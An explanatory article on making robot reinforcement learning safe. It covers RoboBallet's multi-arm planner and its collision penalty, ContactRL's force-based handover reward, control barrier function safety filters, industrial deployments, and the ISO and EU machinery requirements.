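RoboBallet, a learned planner for groups of robot arms, trains in a simulator with a check of this kind, which holds an arm still if a command would make it collide. Arms therefore never collide during training, and the collision penalty applies to attempted collisions. Google DeepMind, University College London and the robot-software company Intrinsic developed the planner together (Lai, Go and colleagues, *RoboBallet*, 2025). It plans for up to eight arms that share 40 tasks in one workcell, a bounded factory station where robots work on a part.

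### Allocation, order and movement

Each arm has seven joints. A task is a position and orientation that the tip of an arm must reach, for example to make a spot weld. Any arm may do any task, in any order. The planner must assign the tasks to arms, order each arm's tasks, and find movements between them that avoid the obstacles and the other arms.

The first two decisions alone allow about $5 \times 10^{55}$ plans for 40 tasks and eight arms. The movements add 56 joint angles. A grid with a hundred divisions per joint, which gave a trillion cells for a six-joint arm, would have $10^{112}$ cells here. Sampling planners such as RRT avoid the grid, but their running time still grows exponentially with the number of joints. According to Lai and colleagues, a sampling planner that has to move all the arms at once is practical for at most two arms.

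Planning one arm at a time is easier, but the later arms must avoid the earlier ones as moving obstacles. One workaround is to block off all the space an arm sweeps through, even though the arm occupies each part only briefly. This can rule out good plans or leave no plan at all.

Splitting the problem into stages also loses information. The time an arm takes to get from one task to the next depends on what the other arms are doing, whereas the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities, has fixed distances. The time also depends on the arm's posture. A seven-joint arm can usually hold its tip in one place in infinitely many postures, much as a person can keep a hand on a table and swing the elbow, and a posture that suits one weld may be a bad starting point for the next.

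The largest earlier system that Lai and colleagues cite handled five robots and ten tasks by alternating between a task planner and a motion planner. Factories mostly rely on people to design the movements by hand and add interlocks, signals that make one arm wait until another has left a shared area. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours, and changing the part or the layout means redoing much of it. Intrinsic estimates the total for the world's 4.3 million industrial robots at more than 100 million hours, but that figure assumes an average of 24 hours per robot.

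### A graph of arms, tasks and obstacles

RoboBallet gives up probabilistic completeness and moves most of the computation into training. The trained neural network then chooses the next movements of all the arms simultaneously.

The network's input is a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. Every arm, task and obstacle is a node. Edges run in both directions between each pair of arms, but only from tasks and obstacles to arms, because the network controls only the arms. An arm's node contains its joint angles, their speeds and the time it must still spend on its current task. A task's node records only whether an arm has completed it. The edges contain relative positions, such as a task's position relative to an arm's tip. The network also receives the time since the start of the episode, as a share of the time limit, and the fraction of tasks solved so far.

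For each edge, the network computes a message from the edge's own data and the two nodes it connects. It then adds the messages that reach each arm and converts the sum, together with the arm's own data, into seven joint velocities. The same learned function processes every edge, so the network has to learn only once how to approach a task or avoid an obstacle. More arms or tasks add edges but no parameters.

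With 30 obstacles, going from four arms and 10 tasks to eight arms and 40 tasks raises the number of edges from 176 to 624 by the paper's formula, a factor of about 3.5. The time for one training step rises from 33 to 80 milliseconds, a factor of 2.4, and the number of training steps the network needs hardly grows. The classical methods, by contrast, face exponential growth.

Every 0.1 seconds, the policy sets a target velocity for each joint. The simulator limits these to speeds and accelerations the arms can reach, then checks whether the movement would make an arm hit itself, another arm or an obstacle. If so, it sets that arm's velocities to zero for the step. An arm solves a task when its tip comes within 2.5 cm and 15 degrees of the target. It then stays still for 0.5 seconds, which represents the actual work and encourages the policy to divide the tasks evenly.

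### A penalty worth 600 tasks

The score of a state is the fraction of tasks solved:

$$S(s) = \frac{N_{\text{done}}(s)}{N_{\text{total}}(s)}$$

The reward for a step is the increase in this score, minus a penalty for each arm whose command would have caused a collision:

$$R = S(s') - S(s) - C_{\text{col}}\,N_{\text{colliding}}$$

The paper's equation adds the last term, and its supplement lists $C_{\text{col}}$ as 15.0. Taken literally, this would reward collisions. The paper describes the term as a penalty, so the formula above subtracts it.

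With 40 tasks, solving one earns a reward of 0.025 and solving all 40 earns 1. A solved task stays solved, so an arm can't collect more reward by returning to it, as it can under some rewards for progress. The penalty for one rejected command is 15, which equals the reward for solving 600 tasks, unless the training software rescales one of the two terms.

The reward includes no penalty per time step, but the discount factor of 0.94 per step encourages the arms to finish quickly. A task solved after one second counts for 54% of its full reward, and one solved after 4.5 seconds for only 6%. Lai and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the collision penalty is unnecessary in theory, since an arm that the simulator stops loses time, which already lowers the return. They kept the penalty because in practice it reduced attempted collisions and shortened execution time.

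The difference in size between the two signals probably explains much of this. Suppose an arm would solve its last two tasks one and two seconds from now. Their discounted value is about 0.021, and a one-step delay reduces it by 6%, or roughly 0.001. A network that is still learning can easily miss a difference that small. The explicit penalty is about 12,000 times as large and arrives at the same step as the bad command.

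It also teaches the arms not to repeat blocked commands, which a robot behind a safety filter may do. Each blocked command lowers the reward, so the policy learns to choose commands that the simulator will allow.

A penalty much smaller than 15 would be enough to make an optimal policy avoid collisions. At any point, the remaining reward is worth at most 1, so any penalty above 1 outweighs it, provided the arms can stop in time and avoid further penalties by standing still. Lai and colleagues tuned their main settings with an automatic optimiser, so 15 is probably a value that worked well in training rather than an estimate of what a crash would cost.

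RoboBallet's arms learned to work, even though a penalty this large might be expected to make them freeze. One reason may be that the simulator is deterministic and there is usually a safe way to reach each task. The optimal policy then never incurs the penalty, and Massiani and colleagues found large penalties harmless in that situation. The penalty also comes immediately after the command that caused it, so learning doesn't depend on tracing it back through many earlier moves.

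The check still runs after training. To plan for a new cell, RoboBallet runs the policy step by step in the simulator and records the movements. If the policy is poor, the arms stall or leave tasks unfinished, but the recorded plan still contains no collision that the simulator can detect. The reward determines how much useful work the arms do within the limits set by the check.

### Learning from failed attempts

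An untrained policy almost never receives any reward. An arm tip placed at random positions and orientations within a cubic metre would match a given task about once in 16 million tries. Designers often solve this by giving partial credit for moving closer, but such a shaped reward is hard to design well and must change with the type of task.

RoboBallet uses *hindsight experience replay* (HER) instead. After a failed episode, the software makes a copy in which some of the tasks, chosen at random, are moved onto the paths the arms took. Suppose an arm had to reach a weld on the left of the part but passed over the right side after 2.3 seconds. In the copy, the task is at that point on the right, so the arm solves it at step 23 and earns a reward of 0.025. The network then trains on a mixture of failures and successes. Because it receives each task's position as an input, it can learn from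 the copies how to reach tasks elsewhere.

The copies change where the tasks are but not what counts as solving them. An arm therefore gets no reward for coming close, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much to give. In these experiments, HER worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward, and Lai and colleagues chose it for simplicity. HER helps less with the obstacles because the substitute tasks lie wherever an arm happened to move, probably often in open space, while the real tasks lie next to surfaces.

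HER needs a learning algorithm that can use experience from movements the current policy would not choose. RoboBallet uses a modified version of Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3). It trains the policy network together with two *critics*, networks that estimate the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. Each critic learns from the target

$$r + \gamma\,Q\bigl(s', \pi(s')\bigr)$$

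where $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would take in the next state. Q-learning would use the best of all possible actions there, but no program can compare every combination of 56 joint velocities. The policy in turn shifts towards actions that the critics rate highly. A policy trained this way tends to find actions whose value a critic has overestimated, so TD3 uses the lower of the two estimates in its targets.

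Lai and colleagues removed the delayed updates that give the algorithm part of its name, because the delays added little stability. They also shrank the random exploration moves over time, so that the arms explore widely at first and solve tasks more precisely later.

### Training time and plan quality

Each training episode took place in a new, randomly generated cell. The researchers placed four or eight arms along 1.6-metre rails, added 30 boxes of random size and position, and put the tasks on the boxes' surfaces. Training used about a million such cells, with 64 processor cores generating episodes and one graphics processor updating the networks.

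The policy solved 95% of tasks after 6 to 24 hours of training, depending on the size of the problem, and its plans kept improving for another two to six days. Some of the remaining tasks may have been impossible, because the researchers checked only that at least one arm could hold the required pose without touching anything, not that it had a clear path there. The trained policies also performed well in a cell built from aluminium struts that was not used in training.

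For eight arms and 40 tasks, one planning step takes about 0.3 milliseconds on a GPU and 30 milliseconds on a single CPU core. At those rates, computing a 4.5-second plan takes about 14 milliseconds on the GPU and 1.4 seconds on the CPU core.

#### The comparison with a classical planner

Lai and colleagues knew of no published method that could handle the full problem, so they compared RoboBallet with a classical planner on a simplified one. They generated ten sets of 20 tasks for four arms. Each arm had five tasks that only it could reach, so there was no need to decide which arm should do which task. For each arm, they tested every order of its five tasks, with up to eight postures per task, and planned the movements with RRT-Connect, a version of RRT that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal. Five tasks with eight postures each allow about 3.9 million combinations of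 order and posture per arm.

With eight postures per task, the baseline produced plans that took about as long to execute as RoboBallet's, but it used orders of magnitude more computation. Two differences complicate the comparison. The baseline had to reach each pose exactly, while RoboBallet could stop up to 2.5 cm and 15 degrees away, which favours RoboBallet. The baseline also planned for each arm while ignoring the others, so its combined plan might contain collisions, and removing them would take extra time. The test indicates that the learned plans are competitive for four arms with fixed assignments. It doesn't measure how far the plans for eight arms and 40 shared tasks are from the best possible ones.

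Intrinsic makes the stronger claim that the plans often outperform traditional methods and expert designs by about 25% in laboratory tests. The paper does not compare the plans with movements designed by experts, so this figure has less support than the others.

#### More arms and better positions

The researchers measured the benefit of extra arms by searching for the best arm positions for each team size on ten sets of 20 tasks. The average execution time fell from about 7.5 seconds with four arms to 4.5 seconds with eight. This is a reduction of 40%, not the 60% that the paper reports and Intrinsic repeats. The error may have arisen because the new time is 60% of the old one.

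The result is still close to the best that could be expected. Four arms do five tasks each, but eight arms cannot divide 20 tasks equally, so some must do three. At the same time per task, three tasks would take three fifths of 7.5 seconds, or 4.5 seconds.

Fast planning also makes it practical to test many layouts of a cell. An optimiser chose arm positions, RoboBallet planned the work for them, and the optimiser used the execution time to choose the next positions. Compared with a default layout with one arm at each corner of the table, the best positions improved execution time on all ten test sets, by up to 33%. Most of the gain came from dividing the tasks more evenly, and the rest came from shorter movements. Lai and colleagues also suggest using the planner to prepare backup plans for arm breakdowns, because preparing them by hand is too laborious for more than one failure.

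### From the simulator to four real arms

Only the four-arm version ran on hardware. The researchers trained a separate model for it, with two additions to the reward. One rewarded the arms for returning to their starting positions, but only after they had completed every task, so they had no reason to stay there instead of working. The other was a small penalty on the square of each joint's acceleration, to discourage unnecessary or abrupt movements.

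They also trained this model to keep a safety margin of 1 cm. The basic reward is the same for a gap of 1 mm as for one of half a metre, so the fastest plan may pass very close to an obstacle. Random moves during training corrected this for SARSA in the cliff walk, but they don't here because TD3 is an off-policy method.

A real arm needs some clearance because it never follows the plan exactly. The planner issues one command every 0.1 seconds, and the researchers used smooth curves to fill in the movement between commands at 1,000 points per second. The simulator checks for collisions only once per planning step. Between checks, a tip moving at one metre per second travels 10 cm, and the smoothed path may differ slightly from the one checked in the simulator. Real arms also need time to brake, while the simulator can set their velocities to zero at once, so the same check would not be enough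 to filter out unsafe commands on a real arm.

In the test with four arms, the arms could carry out the plans after little extra processing. The paper does not report how many plans the researchers tried or how many failed, so readers cannot estimate a collision rate from it. Lai and colleagues recommend further processing to keep plans within limits on torque and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes.

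The task was also simpler than factory work. The arms moved to poses but did not weld, grip or carry anything. A real weld would need a final straight movement from within the 2.5 cm tolerance to the exact spot, and the tool would have to enter the safety margin to touch the metal. The tasks could be done in any order, and all the arms were the same type. The planner received the exact position of every object and represented all obstacles as boxes. Lai and colleagues expect that they can add most of the missing features, but leave this to future work.

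### Learned robots in production in 2026

Intrinsic still describes factory use of RoboBallet as a future prospect. Other companies say they already use learned robot control in production, although few attribute it to reinforcement learning.

Amazon's warehouses are the largest example. When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that would coordinate the fleet's movements and improve travel time by 10%. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, now describes DeepFleet as a traffic management system for thousands of mobile robots. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes models trained on the recorded positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots, and evaluates them on prediction tasks. The models learn from these records rather than by trial and error.

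Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports the company Nomagic's claim that its vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, is running on robot arms in live warehouses. Nomagic says the model has halved the number of times a person has to step in because of a robot's mistake. Such models can learn by imitating demonstrations, so their use doesn't show that reinforcement learning was involved.

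The clearest report of reinforcement learning on a factory line comes from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. In November 2025, the company announced that its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system was running on a pilot line with Longcheer Technology, which makes phones and tablets for other brands (AgiBot, 2025). AgiBot called this the first application of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes it more narrowly as AgiBot's own first application on an active line.

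AgiBot said that robots could learn new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes and had completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation. It described the conditions as "near-production", so this was not yet ordinary factory work. The Robot Report's article does not explain what kept the robots from damaging parts or equipment while they learned, which matters because a robot on a real line can't rely on a simulator to cancel its bad commands.

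In April 2026, AgiBot announced that its G2 robots had joined Longcheer's mass-production line for tablets, where they load tablets into test stations and sort out the defective ones (AGIBOT, 2026). The company reported a success rate above 99%, up to 310 units per hour and more than 140 hours of cumulative operation. It credited "simulation-based validation, RL, and on-device intelligence". This is evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to a system in production, but the robots may run a policy that AgiBot finished training beforehand rather than continue to learn on the line.

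The operation has since grown. According to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026), eight G2 robots completed 64,828 tasks at the Longcheer factory during a six-day live broadcast in June, with a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean about six or seven failures. In November, AgiBot and Lens Technology announced plans to use dozens more robots for smartphone testing, but Lens has not yet published long-term operating data.

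All these performance figures come from AgiBot. Gasgoo points out that the public information does not fully show whether the robots always keep pace with the line, how long they take to recover from a fault, or how many engineers support them. The figures cover completed tasks and output but do not separately list collisions or emergency stops, so a robot that bumps a test station and still loads the tablet could count as a success.

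## A robot arm that works beside a person

RoboBallet's simulator stopped an arm before it could touch anything, but an arm that takes a screw from someone's open palm may well touch the person. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm trained for this kind of handover. The reward depends on how hard the gripper presses on the hand, and contact does not count as a failure.

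### How the reward charges for force

The robot is a UR3e, a small industrial arm, with a two-finger gripper. At each step, the policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, then commands a short move in three dimensions. An episode ends when the gripper grasps the object, and the simulator truncates it after 150 steps. The learning algorithm is SAC, with a discount factor of 0.99.

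The reward adds four terms. The reach term gives 500 points when the gripper reaches the object and otherwise subtracts its distance from the hand. The force term is zero without contact. With contact, it depends on the force $F$ on the hand, in newtons, and on a threshold of 50 newtons:

$$r_{\text{force}} = \begin{cases} 50\left(1 - \dfrac{F}{50}\right) & \text{if } F \le 50 \\[2ex] -50\,\dfrac{F-50}{50} & \text{if } F > 50 \end{cases}$$

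A third term discourages sudden changes from one move to the next. The published formula gives it a positive sign, which would reward such changes, but the description makes clear that it should be a penalty. The fourth term rewards long steps when the gripper is far from the hand, and this reward shrinks as the gripper gets closer.

Both lines of the force term simplify to $50 - F$, so the reward falls at the same rate below and above the 50-newton threshold. In the final version the term has a weight of 2, so each extra newton lowers the total by 2 points. A touch at 10 newtons earns $500 + 80 = 580$ points, and one at 60 newtons earns $500 - 20 = 480$. The total doesn't fall below zero until the force exceeds 300 newtons, six times the threshold.

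The gentle touch is still worth more, unless it takes too long. With a discount factor of 0.99, 580 points that arrive 19 steps later are worth about the same as 480 now. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, if the arm needed more than 19 extra steps to touch the hand gently, the optimal policy would hit the hand at 60 newtons. The example of the cart beside the pit involved the same trade-off between time and risk.

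### Results in simulation

Mulkana and colleagues trained the arm with several versions of the reward. With the reach term alone, the arm exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of attempts. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 reduced this to 13% without slowing the arm. Doubling the weight made the arm overly cautious. Using all four terms reduced the rate to 0.2% and gave the fastest safe completion time.

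They then compared the final version with two constrained methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC. They trained each method five times and used 1,000 simulated episodes for the tests.

| Method | Success rate | Time per handover | Mean force (standard deviation) | Rate above 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.9 N (14.7) | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.1 N (44.0) | 2.41% |
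| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.8 N (29.6) | 0.20% |

ContactRL has an advantage in completing the task, but it only ties with SAC-Lagrangian on safety, with one recorded violation each. The paper doesn't state the constraint thresholds for the constrained methods, so their low success rates may partly reflect their settings.

Some of the figures also disagree. The abstract gives a success rate of 87.7% instead of 87.17%, and one violation in 1,000 episodes would be 0.1%, not 0.20%. The difference between 0.1% and 0.20% matters little for judging safety, because one violation in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

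### Twelve people and 360 handovers

In the hardware trials, twelve people each held out five objects in two hand positions, repeating each combination three times. A sensor in the robot's wrist measured the force 250 times a second. The force stayed below 10 newtons in all 360 handovers, below 7 in 95% of them, and below 3 in most. Typical forces were highest with a cylinder and a screw and lowest with a cube.

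Mulkana and colleagues had found in simulation that the policy could not guarantee safety by itself once they added randomness to its actions, so on the real arm they smoothed its commands and added a speed limit. The hardware results are for the policy combined with both safeguards, and the paper doesn't report how often the speed limit took effect or how hard the arm would have pressed without it.

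The participants also helped. They were told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup, which compensated for the arm's imprecise aim. In 30 separate reaching tests, only half of the moves ended within 1 cm of the target. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the simulator and the real arm, and partly to the speed limit, which suppressed small corrections near the target. They give no success rate for the real handovers.

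With no violation in 360 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8% per handover, at 95% confidence. The wide margin between 10 and 50 newtons makes a rate that high unlikely for careful adults with an open palm. It is much weaker evidence about someone who is looking away, or whose finger is between the gripper and a table. The simulator represented the hand as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram, so the policy never trained on trapped fingers.

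### The barrier condition

The speed limit used with ContactRL is a simple safety filter. Most such filters use a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, which assigns each state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings a number that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is unsafe. If an arm must stay at least 0.2 m from a person and their current distance apart is $d$ metres, a natural choice is $h = d - 0.2$.

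The filter allows $h$ to fall, but no faster than a rate proportional to $h$ itself:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and the designer chooses the constant $\alpha$. The arm may approach quickly when $h$ is large, but the permitted speed falls as $h$ shrinks, and at $h = 0$ the arm may not come any closer. An arm that starts in a safe state stays in one, because the condition implies $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

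At every control step, the filter looks for the allowed command $u$ that is closest to the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$:

$$\min_u \ \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

This is a *quadratic program* because it minimises a squared distance under limits that are linear in $u$. A computer can solve a small one in well under a millisecond. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

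Suppose the distance is 0.5 m and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. Then $h = 0.3$ m, and if the person stands still, the approach speed may be at most $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ m/s. The policy commands 1.0 m/s towards the person, so the filter reduces the speed to 0.6 m/s. The cap falls to 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.3 m and to zero at 0.2 m. Starting from 0.5 m, an arm that always moves at the cap is still 4 cm outside the minimum distance after one second. Sideways movement and retreat don't reduce the distance, so the filter doesn't change them.

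The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how hard the arm can brake. With $\alpha = 2$, an arm approaching at 1.0 m/s has to start slowing at 0.7 m, but never has to brake harder than 2 m/s². With $\alpha = 10$, it can keep its speed until 0.3 m, but must then brake at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity. If the motors can't brake that hard, the proof doesn't apply to the real arm.

### When the guarantee fails

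The calculation above assumed that the person stood still. If she reaches towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the two speeds add up, so the arm may move towards her at no more than 0.1 m/s. If she reaches at 1.0 m/s, the arm must retreat at 0.4 m/s. An arm with its elbow against a wall may not be able to retreat, in which case the quadratic program has no solution. The designer must decide beforehand what the robot does then. The obvious fallback is to stop the arm, but the person may still move into it.

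The filter also depends on its sensors. If the camera overestimates the distance by 10 cm, the arm will come within 10 cm of the person while $h$ is still zero. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 6 cm at an approach speed of 0.6 m/s. Designers can enlarge the minimum distance to allow for both errors if they know how large the errors can be, but the filter cannot account for a person the camera misses altogether.

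Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, address the part of the problem that concerns the robot's own body. A motor can't change a joint's speed instantly, so their filter, published in July 2026, chooses accelerations instead of speeds. For a limit on position or distance, the condition becomes

$$\ddot h + \lambda \dot h + \frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,h \ge 0$$

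where $\ddot h$ is the rate of change of $\dot h$, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit, and $\zeta$, at least 1, makes the approach more gradual. With $\lambda = 4$ per second and $\zeta = 1$, an arm that has 0.3 m to spare and is closing at 0.6 m/s must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more. The filter applies limits of this kind to joint positions and to the gaps between parts of the robot. It also limits joint speeds and motor torques, all in one quadratic program.

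Muraccioli and colleagues add the filter only after training, so it works with an existing policy. They first tested it on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, using a publicly available policy that someone else had trained without safety limits. In normal use, the filtered arm stayed within half a millimetre of its usual accuracy. When they started the arm in a posture the policy had not trained on, it exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown without the filter, but stayed within the limit with it.

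The harder test used the H1, a humanoid robot whose policy they had trained with CaT, the method that reduces future reward after a violation. These are the violations per second on the real robot:

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter that stays close to the policy's torques | Filter that stays close to its accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
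| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The first filter reduced violations by 92%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the torque limit. Capping each torque at its maximum would also have met that limit, but the hardware test didn't include this simpler method. Joint speed improved only slightly with one filter and got worse with the other. CaT had not trained the policy on joint speed, so the 1.05 doesn't show a failure of CaT, but it had trained the policy on the torque limit.

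In simulation, both filters eliminated every violation. The difference on hardware reflects errors in the model of the robot. The official description of the H1 misstated its mass by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers could correct it only approximately. They prove that if such errors change a joint's acceleration by at most $\delta$, its speed can exceed the limit by at most $\delta/\lambda$. With an error of 2 rad/s² and $\lambda = 20$ per second, the excess is at most 0.1 rad/s. This guarantee is still useful, but it allows violations and requires someone to establish $\delta$.

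On simulated uneven ground, the quadratic program had no solution about 5% of the time with the first filter and 11% with the second. The robot then either damped its joints or went back to the policy's torques, capped at their maximum, and in both cases the guarantee no longer held. When the researchers commanded a high speed on flat ground, the filtered humanoid stayed within all its limits but still fell over after about three seconds. The limits didn't cover falling, which would be the main hazard for anyone standing next to the robot.

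### Force limits and the moment of contact

A minimum distance cannot be enforced during a handover, because the gripper has to reach the hand. A barrier function for force, such as $h = 50 - F$, allows contact but does not limit the arm's speed beforehand. The force is zero until contact, so $h$ stays at 50 and the filter permits any approach. Suppose the arm then meets a hand that resists like a spring of 4,000 newtons per metre. If the arm keeps moving at 0.5 m/s, the force rises by 2,000 newtons per second and passes 50 newtons after 25 milliseconds. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter would have allowed a rise of only 100 newtons per second at first contact, or a speed of 2.5 cm/s, but it begins to act only after the impact.

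*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general difficulty. The equations of motion switch abruptly when a robot touches a surface, sticks to it or starts to slide, so a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid. The paper describes filters that limit force, especially near these transitions, but a filter can slow the arm in time only if it detects the contact before it happens.

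ContactRL's filter avoids the problem by limiting the gripper's kinetic energy at all times:

$$h = 0.30 - \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

The energy is in joules, and $m$ is 0.93 kg, which gives a top speed of 0.80 m/s. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter scales the velocity down and keeps its direction. Mulkana and colleagues argue that this implicitly keeps the force below 50 newtons, but the force also depends on what the gripper hits. If a spring of stiffness $k$ absorbs all the energy $E$, the peak force is $\sqrt{2Ek}$. For 0.30 joules and 4,000 newtons per metre, that is 49 newtons. If the contact is two and a half times as stiff, as a knuckle against a table might be, the peak force is 77 newtons.

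If the moving parts behind the gripper add the equivalent of another kilogram, the kinetic energy at the same top speed rises to 0.62 joules. An arm that presses slowly on a trapped hand has almost no kinetic energy, so this filter would not stop it. That would require a separate limit on force or motor torque.

*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, September 2026) divides the work between reward and filter differently. A simulated arm pushes a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by 17 degrees. Each task sets a maximum force along the hole, between 6.5 and 9 newtons in training, and a permitted range for the controller's *gain*, which determines how stiffly the arm corrects a position error.

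The controller enforces a hard limit on gain by changing any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value within it. It can't limit force this way, because force depends on friction and alignment as well as on the command. The policy therefore receives the force limit as an input, and the reward penalises forces close to that limit.

He and Deng counted an attempt as successful only if the peg went in and the force stayed below its limit at every simulation step. The learned policy succeeded in 85.8% of attempts, averaged over five training runs, compared with 50.1% for a controller that kept the gain at the middle of its range. The policy inserted the peg in 96.5% of attempts, so in roughly one attempt in nine it inserted the peg but exceeded the force limit, even though the gain stayed within its range throughout.

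The policy also failed to stay within the force limit reliably outside the training conditions. With a limit of 5.5 newtons, below the training range, the success rate was zero, although most insertions still finished. At the highest friction tested, the success rate was 14.9%. Overall success rates can mislead. In a separate comparison, a policy that never received the force limit succeeded almost as often overall as the full method, at 82.4%, but at the strictest limit in the training range its success rate was 3.1%, compared with 36.9% for the full method.

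### Training with the filter switched on

A filter that is active during training changes what the policy can learn from its mistakes. In this example, the filter reduces commands of 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s, so they all earn the same reward. With no incentive to choose the lower commands, the policy may settle on 2.0 m/s. This does no harm while the filter works, but if someone removes it or a fault disables it, the arm approaches the person at 2.0 m/s.

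The remedy is to reduce the reward when a command has to be corrected. RoboBallet penalizes blocked commands, and He and Deng subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the requested and permitted gain. Their result shows that such a penalty isn't always enough. The permitted range was 1,400 to 1,500, 1,500 to 1,600, or 1,600 to 1,700, but the policy's inputs didn't indicate which. Its requests stayed near 1,550 in all three cases, so the controller corrected most of them in the low and high ranges.

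This is a sensible response to the reward, because 1,550 gives the smallest average penalty of any single request across all three ranges. The policy could have inferred the range from the gain the controller applied, but it made little use of that information. When He and Deng replaced its requests with a constant 1,550 and left the rest of the policy unchanged, performance fell only a little, so much of what looked like skilful adjustment of the gain came from the controller.

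Adding the filter only after training has the opposite problem, since the policy was not trained with the filter's corrections. ContactRL's loss of accuracy near the hand is an example. Muraccioli and colleagues expect that a filter applied early in training could restrict exploration too much, and that one applied late might have little effect if CaT had already removed most violations. They leave testing this to future work. None of these studies trained the same policy with and without its filter, so the choice is still based mainly on reasoning rather than direct comparison.

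### What the standard and the law require

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application, which includes the gripper, the workpieces, the program and the surrounding equipment. The second edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because an integrator can verify and validate a particular application as collaborative, but not a robot by itself.

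Two of its methods resemble the filters described here. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot a safe distance from people, like the barrier function for distance, and a mandatory annex explains how to calculate that distance. *Power and force limiting* permits contact but restricts how hard the robot may hit or press. Another annex gives these limits as non-binding guidance. It distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, where the robot traps or squeezes part of the body, from *transient* contact, a brief impact.

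ContactRL uses a single threshold of 50 newtons for both kinds of contact. This figure comes from research on contact forces and human discomfort, so staying below it does not by itself show that the arm meets the standard's limits. Mulkana and colleagues also plan to study contact area and duration. Area matters because a screw pressing with 10 newtons is harmless if the force is spread over a square centimetre of skin, but may not be if it is concentrated at the screw's point.

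The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover healthcare or consumer products, so it would not apply to robots that help people dress and bathe, which Mulkana and colleagues mention as a future use.

In the European Union, the binding rules for machines are in the Machinery Regulation, not in standards. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, though a European Parliament summary still gives 14 January. Manufacturers must apply the older Machinery Directive through 19 January and the Regulation from 20 January, with no period in which they can choose between them, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. The manufacturer must show through a conformity assessment that the machine meets the essential health and safety requirements,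 then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking.

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, and requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards. The European Commission still has to write those requirements. *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives 2 August 2028 as the expected date, so a company that sells a robot arm that uses machine learning in early 2027 will probably have to meet the general requirements before the specific ones exist.

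A force term in the reward can't replace this assessment. It sets a penalty for force during training, in a simulator that uses a flat plate for a hand, and the trained policy may still exceed the threshold when doing so saves enough time. The standard calls for tests of the finished application, including its contact limits and the settings of its safety functions. It also has requirements for detecting faults, such as a failed sensor, which no reward term addresses.

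ContactRL's 360 force measurements are closer to what an assessor needs, because they come from a real robot arm and real human hands. But they cover only five small objects, one gripper and people who were paying attention. If a factory used the same policy to pick up scalpels, the reward would be unchanged, but this would be a different application under the standard's definition, so the integrator would have to assess the risks again.

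## Reward functions for self-driving cars, checked by hand

ContactRL's designers measured the forces on people's hands after training the policy. An engineer can find some faults in a reward much earlier by calculating the return for a few imagined runs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue. They examined 10 closely, usually with help from the researchers who designed the rewards.

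Their audit has eight checks, and the three with the clearest results require no training. The engineer looks for reward shaping that could change the best policy, compares the return of a drive that ends in a crash with that of a parked car, and calculates how often the car could crash before parking would give a higher return.

### Rewards for driving style

Most of what matters about a drive becomes clear only at the end, when the car has arrived or crashed, so designers often add reward shaping, which is extra reward for intermediate behaviour. Knox and colleagues identify shaping by asking whether each term in the reward measures an outcome or a way of achieving one. Arriving is an outcome, while keeping to the centre of the lane is a way of driving that usually helps the car arrive.

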